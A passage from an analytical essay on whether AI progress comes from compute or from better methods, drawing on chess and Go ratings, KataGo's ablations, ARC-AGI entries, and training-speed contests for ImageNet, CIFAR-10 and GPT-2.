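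The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within days that the winning methods contained human knowledge too. Image networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Sutton himself says that modern vision methods keep this design and a few others like it, so his lesson needs a rule for how much knowledge is too much. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that compute and general methods keep winning but asks for which range of problems. All of Sutton's cases have an easy way to check an answer and plenty of games or examples to learn from. More compute may help less where each trial takes months or nobody agrees on what counts as success.

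The premise about prices has also weakened. At Epoch AI's current figure of 49% more performance per dollar each year, a researcher on a fixed budget waits almost six years for ten times the compute, whereas the premise assumed a wait only "slightly longer" than a typical project. Most of the recent growth in compute came from higher spending, which only a few companies can match.

### What compute bought in chess and Go

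*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures the relationship between compute and playing strength in two of Sutton's examples, chess and Go. It compares the strength of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and of Go programs since 1990, with the speed of the computers involved. Strength is measured in Elo points, the rating system of competitive chess. Ten times the compute was associated with 242 more points in chess and 246 in Go. Either lead gives an expected score of about 80% against the weaker program.

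Compute accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among the chess programs but only 49% among the Go programs. A typical Go program was 396 points off the fitted line, a gap equivalent to about 40 times as much compute, so differences in method could matter a great deal. In chess the typical gap was 180 points, equivalent to about 5.5 times as much compute.

Like the frontier records, these percentages are weaker evidence about causes than they seem, because programmers improved their algorithms in the same decades that computers got faster. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing engineers' experiments, in which extra computing power improved results, and the large sums that owners paid for bigger machines. That is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show that compute produced 88% of the gain.

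They also cite a contrary finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Better software could therefore have replaced most of Deep Blue's hardware, if anyone had known how to write it. Faster hardware also helps, since old programs play much better on modern machines. It is less clear whether programmers could have learned to write the better software without decades of testing on faster machines.

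Go programs needed both new methods and faster hardware. In 2006 Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of possible continuations instead of trying them all, made them much stronger, though still no match for champions. Plaat recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* (preface dated 2020) that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Games researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to help, and many students' theses had confirmed it. Then in 2013 graphics processors made it practical to train a network to play Atari video games from the screen image. AlphaGo combined this kind of learning with tree search.

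### KataGo, and where a fiftyfold saving came from

After DeepMind solved Go with a general method, others found out how much of the compute was necessary. The method, AlphaZero, succeeded AlphaGo Zero and learns from self-play, with no human games or strategy. A network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses those estimates to look ahead. The network then learns to predict the move the search preferred and the result of the game. AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, spread over 5,000 TPUs. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years.

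KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu also made what he calls a crude count of the network evaluations during self-play, weighted by network size, and again found a saving of about 50-fold. KataGo won 60% to 64% of its games in three matches against ELF, so the saving did not make it a weaker player.

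Wu measured what each change contributed by running two-day trainings with one change removed at a time. The table gives the factor by which removing each change slowed training.

| Change | What it does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Searches deeply on a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, so that more games finish | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration with pruning | Makes the search examine unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from the training target | 1.25 |
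| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score | Trains it to predict who will own each point, and the final margin | 1.65 |
| Go features | Supplies facts such as which stones the opponent can capture by force, and shortens the endgame | 1.55 |

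Wu classes the first four techniques as general and the last two as specific to Go. The general factors multiply to 3.6 and the Go-specific ones to 2.6, so on a logarithmic scale the general techniques account for 57% of the measured saving. But the ownership target is a borderline case, because Wu presents it as one use of a general rule, which is to predict the parts of an outcome as well as the outcome itself. When KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target identifies that corner. If we count the ownership target as general, knowledge of Go accounts for a factor of only 1.55, or 20% of the saving.

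The six factors multiply to 9.1, so a factor of about 5.5 in the fiftyfold saving remains unexplained. Wu thinks the product understates the true speed-up, because several techniques helped more as training went on. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. The multiplication also assumes that the changes work independently. We therefore can't say how much of the full saving came from knowledge of Go, but the general techniques account for more than half of what he measured.

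Global pooling resembles a method from image classification, and Facebook researchers had used reply prediction to train a Go program on recorded games, so techniques did move between problems. Adding knowledge also did not stop KataGo's developers from using more compute later. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's first run took 513 GPU-days, and the latest networks in 2022 had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000. Knowledge and scale worked together here, which Sutton thought possible but rare.

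KataGo is not a counterexample to Shah, because Go was no longer an unsolved AI problem. It does show how much compute the first general solution wasted. Had DeepMind known Wu's techniques, it could presumably have trained AlphaZero with much less compute. But a shortage of compute also limited Wu's search for more efficient methods. He had enough compute for only a few test runs, so he mostly guessed how much weight to give his new training targets.

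### Small systems on ARC-AGI

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well people and machines handle problems they could not prepare for. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. For each puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, at least two untrained people found the solution.

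The Tiny Recursive Model from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) is one of the smallest competitive systems. It has 7 million weights, about a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. A single two-layer network updates an internal state six times, then a draft answer once, and repeats this cycle many times. The model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.8% and 1.3%. Training took about three days on four H100 chips. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, the chips could have done at most about 10^21 operations, a four-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

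The saving depends on preparation for this kind of puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids and swapping colours, and took the most common answer across the variants. Each variant also has its own learned code, so the network cannot start on a new puzzle without more training. The best design also depends on the task. Replacing one component raised the score on hard Sudoku puzzles from 74.7% to 87.4% but cut the score on mazes from 85.3% to zero.

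The annual ARC Prize contest on the data-science platform Kaggle produced stronger small systems. Entries ran on four L4 graphics processors without internet access, and the grand prize required a score of 85% (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The next two teams scored 16.5% and 12.6%.

| System | Built for ARC-AGI? | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
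|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | Yes | 7.8% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 4.9% | not reported |
| Grok 4 | No | 16.0% | not reported |
| NVARC | Yes | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's program | Partly | 54% | $31 |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau used the public set, while the contest used a private one, on which ARC Prize does not run commercial models. The costs also exclude training, which favours the general models, but the contest's hardware limits ruled out models as large as Gemini. With those reservations, the specialised systems were cheap for their scores, but the general models scored higher.

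Poetiq's entry combines general and specialised methods. The company wrote a program that prompts Gemini 3 Pro to propose an answer, check it and revise it. The program raised the score by 23 points but cost 38 times as much per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues call such programs domain-specific. In January 2026, they also judged that engineering was the main obstacle to grand-prize accuracy on these puzzles, and that reaching it efficiently would take new ideas. They did not name compute as the main obstacle to either goal.

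### Whether the small systems' techniques have spread

The clearest candidate for transfer is test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights to a puzzle's examples before answering. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman first used it on these puzzles in 2023, and the contest then popularised it. The winning entries of 2024 and 2025 both used it. Ideas spread quickly from one ARC system to another. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the Tiny Recursive Model as a component of NVARC, for example.

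The evidence that they reached the frontier models is weaker. Chollet and colleagues see a common principle, repeated refinement of an answer, in the contest entries and in commercial reasoning models. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, and Google's slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. But OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, so the idea cannot have come from the 2025 entries. Laboratories disclose too little to tell whether any of them uses test-time training or a recursive network of this kind.

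The Tiny Recursive Model may also not scale. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made it worse, probably because the model had too little data. It also gives a fixed answer to each input, which doesn't suit tasks such as writing, where many answers are acceptable.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from general models to ARC-AGI, is easier to document. The second-placed team in 2025 adapted LLaDA-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave its first interim award of 2026 to Tufa Labs, whose small open language model plays by writing and running Python code. Both teams used a general model that someone else had trained, so much of the relevant compute fell outside the contest's hardware limits.

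### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal by acting. The general models improved very fast on this test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra then scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

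The two setups use different harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. In the official harness of the time, the model lost its hidden reasoning after every move and had to work the game out again, and the oldest moves dropped out of view as the record grew.

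The harness mattered more for Astra than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, while the 62.7% run cost $26,100. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Better engineering raised the score and reduced the compute needed to run the model.

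TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because both the model and the harness changed. In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large gain from the model itself, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI used more compute or better training to get it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly the same score as Astra's 99.9% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The claim comes from a vendor promoting its own harness, but if it holds up, a good harness matters even more than Astra's results suggest.

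Unlike Poetiq's program, OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge of ARC-AGI, and the company uses them in its ordinary products. They are a general method that needed little compute, but they were useful only because a very capable model already existed.

Astra wrote its own specialised tools when it was given a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. This is close to what Sutton recommended, because the programs contain specialised knowledge that no person put in.

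### Where generality ends

NVARC's team used a computer to generate more than 100,000 new puzzles by mixing concepts, then trained on them. This puts knowledge of ARC-AGI into the system through training data instead of rules in a program. A frontier laboratory can do the same on a larger scale, and its system will still look general because it also writes letters and fixes code.

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green, the colour ARC-AGI assigns to it, although the test had mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. They can't tell whether Google included the data on purpose, or how much it helped. Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't stop a model from learning the style of puzzle from the public ones.

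Sutton himself has doubts about how general language models are. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. By that standard, the human text on which every language model trains is a form of built-in knowledge, so the language models that represent general methods in the ARC-AGI comparison are less general than they seem.

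A more practical test is how much work people would have to redo for the next problem. For a game without territory, Wu would have to replace KataGo's ownership target but could keep global pooling. NVARC's puzzle generator would be of little use for the games in ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI's memory settings would need no change. It is not known how much of the work on Astra itself would have to be redone. OpenAI had time to train it on similar games, because the ARC-AGI-3 contest opened with 25 public games in March 2026 and Astra came out in September.

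A laboratory with enough compute can generate practice material for one benchmark after another. Its method would then fit both of Shah's categories, general and specialised, because it would use compute to produce domain knowledge.

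## Training contests on problems already solved: ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and GPT-2

In 2018, Kythe's main evidence that compute was plentiful came from DAWNBench, a Stanford University contest that opened in late 2017. The organisers fixed a target score and compared entries only on time and cost. For ImageNet the target was 93% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 93% of test photographs. Researchers had already trained networks that did better, so entrants knew the target was within reach.

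### The DAWNBench record

According to Kythe, Stanford's baseline entry took 10 days and cost $1,112, though the record team's slides, NVIDIA's *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, give 13 days. Less than a year later, the research and teaching group fast.ai had one entry that took 18 minutes (800 times faster than 10 days) and cost $35, and another that took 30 minutes and cost $14 (80 times cheaper).

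Both ratios make the new methods look better than they were. The 18-minute run used 128 of NVIDIA's new V100 processors, while the baseline used eight older K80s. Kythe also priced the baseline at Amazon's normal rate but the fast.ai entries at the rate for spot machines, Amazon's equivalent of Google's preemptible ones. The team's own account, *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018), puts the spot rate about 70% lower. An early leaderboard from Stanford DAWN, the group that ran the contest, implies a price of $24.48 an hour for a machine with eight V100s. At that price the 18-minute run would have cost about $118, making it nine times cheaper than the baseline, not 32 times. Kythe defended using the lower price because the team had to write software to make spot machines practical, which he considered part of the engineering.

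The faster run also used more compute than a slower one from the same group. In April 2018 fast.ai trained its network in 2 hours 57 minutes on one machine with eight V100s, or about 24 GPU-hours. The 18-minute run took 39 GPU-hours, even though the team had improved its methods in the meantime. Processors that share a training run must exchange their results after every step, and this is slow between machines. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reports that communication in fast.ai's entry took 18% of the time within one machine and 53% across several.

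Times kept falling after that. The final leaderboard on Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page lists Huawei at 2 minutes 43 seconds in May 2019, also on 128 V100s but with a faster network between machines, and Alibaba at 2 minutes 38 seconds in March 2020. The cheapest entry cost $7.43.

Stanford closed the contest that month in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark it had helped to create. MLPerf's first round, in 2018, had seven tasks, including ImageNet, translation, recommendation and Go. The organisers fixed the network and training algorithm for each task and let entrants adjust only some settings, so MLPerf mostly compares hardware and the software that drives it. Nobody entered an accelerator for the Go task, because simulating the games was the bottleneck, much as Kythe had observed of Dota. MLPerf has since dropped ImageNet. In the 2025 training rounds, the largest task was pre-training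 Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights, to a set score.

### Separating method from hardware

Comparing entries on identical machines better shows how much the methods contributed. On eight V100s, the ImageNet time fell from 15 hours in January 2018 to 3 hours in April. On a single Google Cloud TPU, it fell from 12 hours 30 minutes to 2 hours 44 minutes. Both are speedups of nearly fivefold within months.

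A commenter on Kythe's post objected to the V100 figure. The 15-hour entry used 32-bit numbers, while fast.ai used 16-bit numbers, which the V100's Tensor Cores (circuits built for matrix multiplication) handle much faster. The chip can do at most 15.7 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and 125 trillion on the Tensor Cores. The commenter expected the switch to 16-bit numbers alone to make training more than five times faster, which would leave none of the speedup for the other tricks to explain.

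Measurements by Coleman and colleagues suggest that the switch brought less than that. They found that fast.ai's network spent about 85% of its time on operations that did not use the Tensor Cores. Suppose that in 32-bit arithmetic the Tensor Core work would have taken eight times as long, and everything else twice as long because each number takes twice the memory. A 100-minute run would then have taken 15 × 8 + 85 × 2 = 290 minutes. So the switch explains at most a factor of about 2.9, and a factor of at least 1.7 must have come from elsewhere.

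The TPU result doesn't have this problem, because Google's entries used a 16-bit format from the start. According to Kythe's reading of the code, the first halving, to about 6 hours, came from better normalisation, a change to the training labels, a revised image loader and newer versions of Google's software. The second halving came when Google's engineers adopted fast.ai's ideas of training on small images first and using a better learning-rate schedule.

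The commenter argued instead that the speed-ups were weak evidence of what would drive future progress. Hardware had been changing fast, each change left the old software badly adapted, and engineers were catching up. This explanation fits the first halving on the TPU fairly well but the second less well, since fast.ai's ideas would have saved work on older hardware too. Kythe accepted much of the argument but thought it did not explain why most researchers had not pursued such easy savings. Kythe also doubted that clever ideas could keep doubling the speed at that pace.

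### How each trick saves work

Progressive resizing means training on small images first and larger ones later. The arithmetic in an image network grows roughly with the number of pixels, so a 128-by-128-pixel image needs about a third as much as the usual 224-by-224. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, reasons that a network doesn't need fine detail to learn what cats and dogs generally look like, but does need it to distinguish dog breeds. The team finished on 288-pixel images, which took more computation but raised the accuracy. The method makes training less reliable. When Coleman and colleagues reran each of fast.ai's entries five times, the one-machine version reached 93% accuracy in four runs and the four-machine version in three.

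Mixed-precision training does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps 32-bit numbers where rounding would do harm. Many of the gradients used to update the weights are so small that they round to zero in 16 bits. To prevent this, engineers multiply the loss by a large constant before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same constant.

Warm-up means starting training at a low learning rate and raising it gradually. A high rate reduces the number of passes needed through the data, but large steps can make training fail at the start, when the weights are still random. Engineers lower the rate again towards the end. Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory found that a slow rise to very high rates could make training five to ten times faster. Howard complains of the sort of neglect Kythe had in mind: Smith's paper was turned down for publication and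 no major software library included the method, although a fast.ai student programmed it within a day of hearing about it. But the method worked much better on CIFAR-10, a test with tiny images, than on ImageNet, where fast.ai could not reach 93% at very high rates and used progressive resizing instead.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training examples. Normalisation layers keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale and have a few adjustable values. Shrinking these values does little to prevent memorising and interferes with the scale. Engineers at Tencent had stopped applying weight decay to them, and fast.ai saved about two passes through the data by doing the same.

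A last trick changed only the test. Researchers usually cropped each photograph to a central square before the network labeled it. The team used the whole rectangle instead, which raised the score without making the network learn any faster. They could therefore stop training sooner, and reached 93% in 23% less time.

### Why larger batches stop helping

The other main trick was to enlarge the batch, the group of examples used to compute each correction to the weights. Large batches keep many processors busy at once and cut the time they spend exchanging results. The benefit runs out because each correction is a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the weights. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, but once the estimate is good, more averaging hardly improves it.

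OpenAI's Sam McCandlish and colleagues put this into a formula in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). If B is the batch size and K the critical batch size,

updates needed = S × (1 + K/B)

examples needed = S × K × (1 + B/K),

where S is the number of updates that training would need with no noise at all. Far below K, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates and costs almost no extra arithmetic. Far above K, doubling the batch nearly doubles the arithmetic and saves almost no updates. At K itself, training takes twice the smallest possible number of updates and twice the smallest possible number of examples.

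Coleman and colleagues report that in MLPerf's ImageNet entries, going from one machine to 80 raised the number of images processed per second 28-fold but cut training time only 22-fold, because the larger batch needed 82 passes through the data instead of 63. Fitting the formula to those two entries gives a critical batch size of about 36,000 images. The last two rows of the table extend the fit to larger batches.

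| Batch size | Passes through the data | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (measured) | 63 | 18,900 |
| 16,000 (measured) | 82 | 6,150 |
| 64,000 (formula) | 158 | about 2,960 |
| 256,000 (formula) | 462 | about 2,170 |

Two data points are too few to test the formula, and the entrants also changed other settings between them, so the lower rows are only an illustration. On these figures, the last step takes almost three times as much arithmetic and saves about a quarter of the updates, so a laboratory could not train this network much faster by buying more processors.

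The critical batch size differs between problems and changes during training. As a network improves, the useful signal in each correction gets weaker relative to the noise, so averaging over more examples helps more. This is a reason to increase the batch size partway through, as fast.ai did. Mintlify's guide to nanochat, a program for training small language models, describes a batch of half a million tokens tuned for a 12-layer model. A 26-layer model did better with a million. McCandlish and colleagues found that harder tasks generally have larger critical batches, which supports Shah's argument. A harder problem can use much more hardware than a solved one like ImageNet, where adding more soon stops helping.

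### ImageNet since 2012, and its size next to AlphaGo

DAWNBench covered two and a half years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI studied a longer period in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They counted the operations that successive networks needed in training to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy, so faster chips do not affect their result. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year.

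ImageNet was still an open problem in the first of those years, so it seems that the compute a problem requires does fall before anyone solves it. This happened even though many of the designers wanted higher accuracy, or networks small enough for a phone, more than they wanted to reduce training compute. But the 44-fold saving applies to a score that AlexNet had already reached, and it is small beside the 300,000-fold rise on OpenAI's chart over roughly the same years.

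The leaderboard also provides a check on Shah's statement that ImageNet needs four orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaGo. Eight V100s could do at most 1.1 × 10^19 operations (0.12 petaflop/s-days) in 2 hours 57 minutes. Coleman and colleagues found that entries ran at as little as a tenth of the hardware's top speed, so the true figure may be nearer 0.01. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, between 15,000 and 150,000 times as much, so Shah's four orders of magnitude is right for AlphaGo Zero or a little low.

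That figure is much too high for the original AlphaGo. In its 2016 *Nature* paper, DeepMind reports about 29 days of training on 50 GPUs. If each GPU ran at a third of a rated speed of 5 trillion operations a second, which is a guess at the hardware of the time, the total is about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, only 20 to 200 times the ImageNet run. This excludes the self-play games that produced training data. Shah probably had AlphaGo Zero in mind, since that is the program on OpenAI's chart, but Shah's example of careful tuning was the original AlphaGo. ImageNet is the smaller problem in both cases.

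### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, such as cats, frogs and lorries. DAWNBench set the target at 94% accuracy. According to Wccftech, the baseline took 2 hours 31 minutes on one GPU, and fast.ai's students cut this to 2 minutes 54 seconds on eight V100s. They also cut the lowest cost from $8.35 to $0.26.

Again, the entries on identical hardware are more informative. On a single V100, the time fell from 68 minutes in January 2018 to 79 seconds later that year, in an entry by David Page of the British company Myrtle. Lambda's *ResNet9* notes that Page needed less than a sixteenth of the processor time of fast.ai's eight-GPU record. By October 2019 the single-V100 record was 58 seconds, a 70-fold speedup in under two years. In 2024 Keller Jordan, an independent researcher at the time, reported reaching 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on a single A100,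 a newer GPU.

Part of this gain came from using smaller networks. The January entry used a network with 50 layers. Howard's group found that an 18-layer network of the same kind reached 94% in 10 minutes, compared with 15 for the 50-layer one, and Page's network had nine layers. Once people know that a small network can barely pass 94%, they have no reason to train a larger one, even if it would eventually score higher.

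### GPT-2

Jordan also started the best-known contest of this kind for language models. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on eight H100 processors. Under the rules, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it hasn't seen, and entrants may not alter the text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or 3.8%.

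The GPT-2 contest started from a reproduction of the model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, which took 45 minutes to train in May 2024. By January 2025 contestants had cut this to 3 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then barely changed until July, when it began to fall again. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, the latest at 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In June Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds, 35 times faster than Karpathy's run.

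Most of the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic. By the time the record had fallen to three minutes, the training code needed 0.73 billion tokens of text, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI models to help estimate the number of operations in each record run. He attributes almost all of the speed-up to fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 to running them faster. That factor may be small because Karpathy's program was already well optimised for the hardware.

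METR sorted the records by where the idea came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first group makes up more than half of the progress. Karpathy had deliberately reproduced an old model, so many of the early records only brought a 2019 design up to date with what leading laboratories were already doing. The large share of known techniques is therefore weaker support for Kythe than it first appears.

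The most important invention was Muon, a new rule for turning the measured errors into corrections. Ordinary training rules tend to make large corrections in a few directions and tiny ones in all the others. Muon treats each layer's corrections as a matrix and makes them about equally large in all directions. It uses an approximation that adds less than 2% to the running time, and the model then needs about a third fewer examples. Jordan worked out many of the details on CIFAR-10, a ten-category picture test, and Chinese laboratories later used Muon for the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Larger experiments are needed to show how many of the other gains also carry over to that scale.

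Some of the gains can't transfer outside the contest. In early 2025 the organisers banned a setting that cut timed training by about 3 seconds but added some 25 minutes of untimed preparation. The setting improved contest times, but nobody who just wanted a trained model would use it.

### How much cheaper GPT-2 has become

Estimates of the total saving since 2019 vary a lot. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI paid $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2, while beating its test score in January 2026 cost about $73. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss and attributes it to better algorithms.

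| Estimate | Fall since 2019 | Rate per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, method only | about 30-fold | 1.6 | Operations, with the same data |
| Gundlach, with data | about 300-fold | 2.2 | Operations, including better choice and use of data |
| Karpathy, in Willison | 600-fold | 2.5 | Dollars, including cheaper hardware |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 700-fold | 2.5 | Training time |

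The last two figures are similar, but they measure different things. Gundlach estimates that hardware prices had fallen roughly tenfold by 2024, which leaves a factor of about 60 in Karpathy's 600 for everything else. The 700-fold figure closely matches an estimate of 707 by Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, which METR describes as a speed-up on fixed hardware. That speed-up includes gains from number formats and faster software as well as fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller account would have to consider what the models can do beyond predicting text, and whether the gains depend on scale.

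Estimates that count only operations, with the data held fixed, are closer together. METR gives both Whitfill's and Gundlach's rates as 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, almost the same as the rate Hernandez and Brown found for ImageNet. Frontier training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year, so on a logarithmic scale, efficiency at a fixed, modest target has improved about a third as fast.

METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% improvement in the GPT-2 record costs about $2,500 in human labour. At Karpathy's price of about $24 an hour for eight H100s, a 77-second run costs 52 cents, so a 1% saving is half a cent, and it would take nearly half a million runs to recover the labour cost. On a single run that costs $100 million, a 1% saving is a million dollars. If finding that saving also cost about $2,500, which nobody has shown, it would clearly be worth the money. Researchers on small problems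 could therefore have good reason to ignore such tricks while frontier laboratories looked hard for them, roughly as Shah expected.

### What a fixed target leaves out

None of these contests can show whether a trick raises the best achievable score. Suppose two hypothetical methods follow the scaling law from the first section. The first has an error of 4 + 10/√C per cent and the second has an error of 2 + 60/√C per cent, where C is compute. In a contest with a target of 5%, the first method wins because it needs 100 units of compute and the second needs 400. But the first method's error can never fall below 4%, while the second's does so beyond 900 units. A researcher working on an unsolved problem would therefore want the second method, even though it would lose the contest.

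Something like this happened on a small scale in DAWNBench. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) reports that entrants could tune their training to reach 91% or 92% accuracy sooner, but that this could stop the network from ever reaching 93%. Coleman and colleagues also tested the trained networks on 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. The fast.ai networks, which used the fast training methods, scored between 91.3% and 91.9%, slightly below the 92.2% of an ordinary network of the same design. An ordinary network with 152 layers scored highest, at 93.2%.

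A newer contest for language models fixes the training text at 100 million tokens, sets no limit on compute or time, and ranks entries by lowest loss. Methods too slow for a speed contest, such as training very large models with heavy regularisation, can win it.

Howard concluded from the ImageNet record that major results have never needed large amounts of compute. The record is weak support for this because it matched a result that others had already achieved. His better evidence is a list of ideas that people developed without large machines, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and ReLU, a simple rule for whether a unit passes on its signal. Both ideas helped raise the best scores, but when AlexNet used them in 2012, it also used two graphics processors and a training run that was unusually large for the time.

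## Experiments on whether efficiency gains grow with scale

The training contests show that people can cut the compute needed for a known result many times over, but not whether the same methods would cut it by the same factor on a run a million times larger. If they would, progress depends somewhat less on compute, because a laboratory with a fixed stock of machines could keep advancing by finding more such methods. But a method that saves little until the run is large is of little use to a laboratory without the compute for large runs.

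### A gain that depends on compute

Researchers usually give the compute-equivalent gain as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute. If the old method needs compute C to reach some result and the new method needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at compute C.

Suppose the old method's removable error falls as C^(−0.06). A first new method does whatever the old one does with a third of the compute, at any budget, so f(C) = 3. A second new method has an error that falls faster, as C^(−0.08), and it performs exactly as well as the old method at 10^12 FLOP. Setting the two errors equal gives

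f(C) = (C/10^12)^(1 − 0.06/0.08) = (C/10^12)^0.25.

Every ten-thousandfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by ten.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Gain of the first method | Gain of the second method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 3 | 10 |
| 10^20 | 3 | 100 |
| 10^24 | 3 | 1,000 |

The first method reduces the compute needed for the same work to a third, regardless of scale. The second method's gains grow with scale, so it most benefits those who already have the most compute. Someone who compared the two only below about 8 × 10^13 FLOP would choose the first method, even though the second is better for larger training runs.

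### Removing one improvement at a time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to find out which innovations produced this gain. They started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

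No single change cut the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. Moving the normalisation layers to the start of each block cut it by a factor of 1.87. Replacing the older SGD optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into corrections to the weights) with AdamW, now the standard, cut it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The learning-rate schedules tested differed in efficiency by less than 5%.

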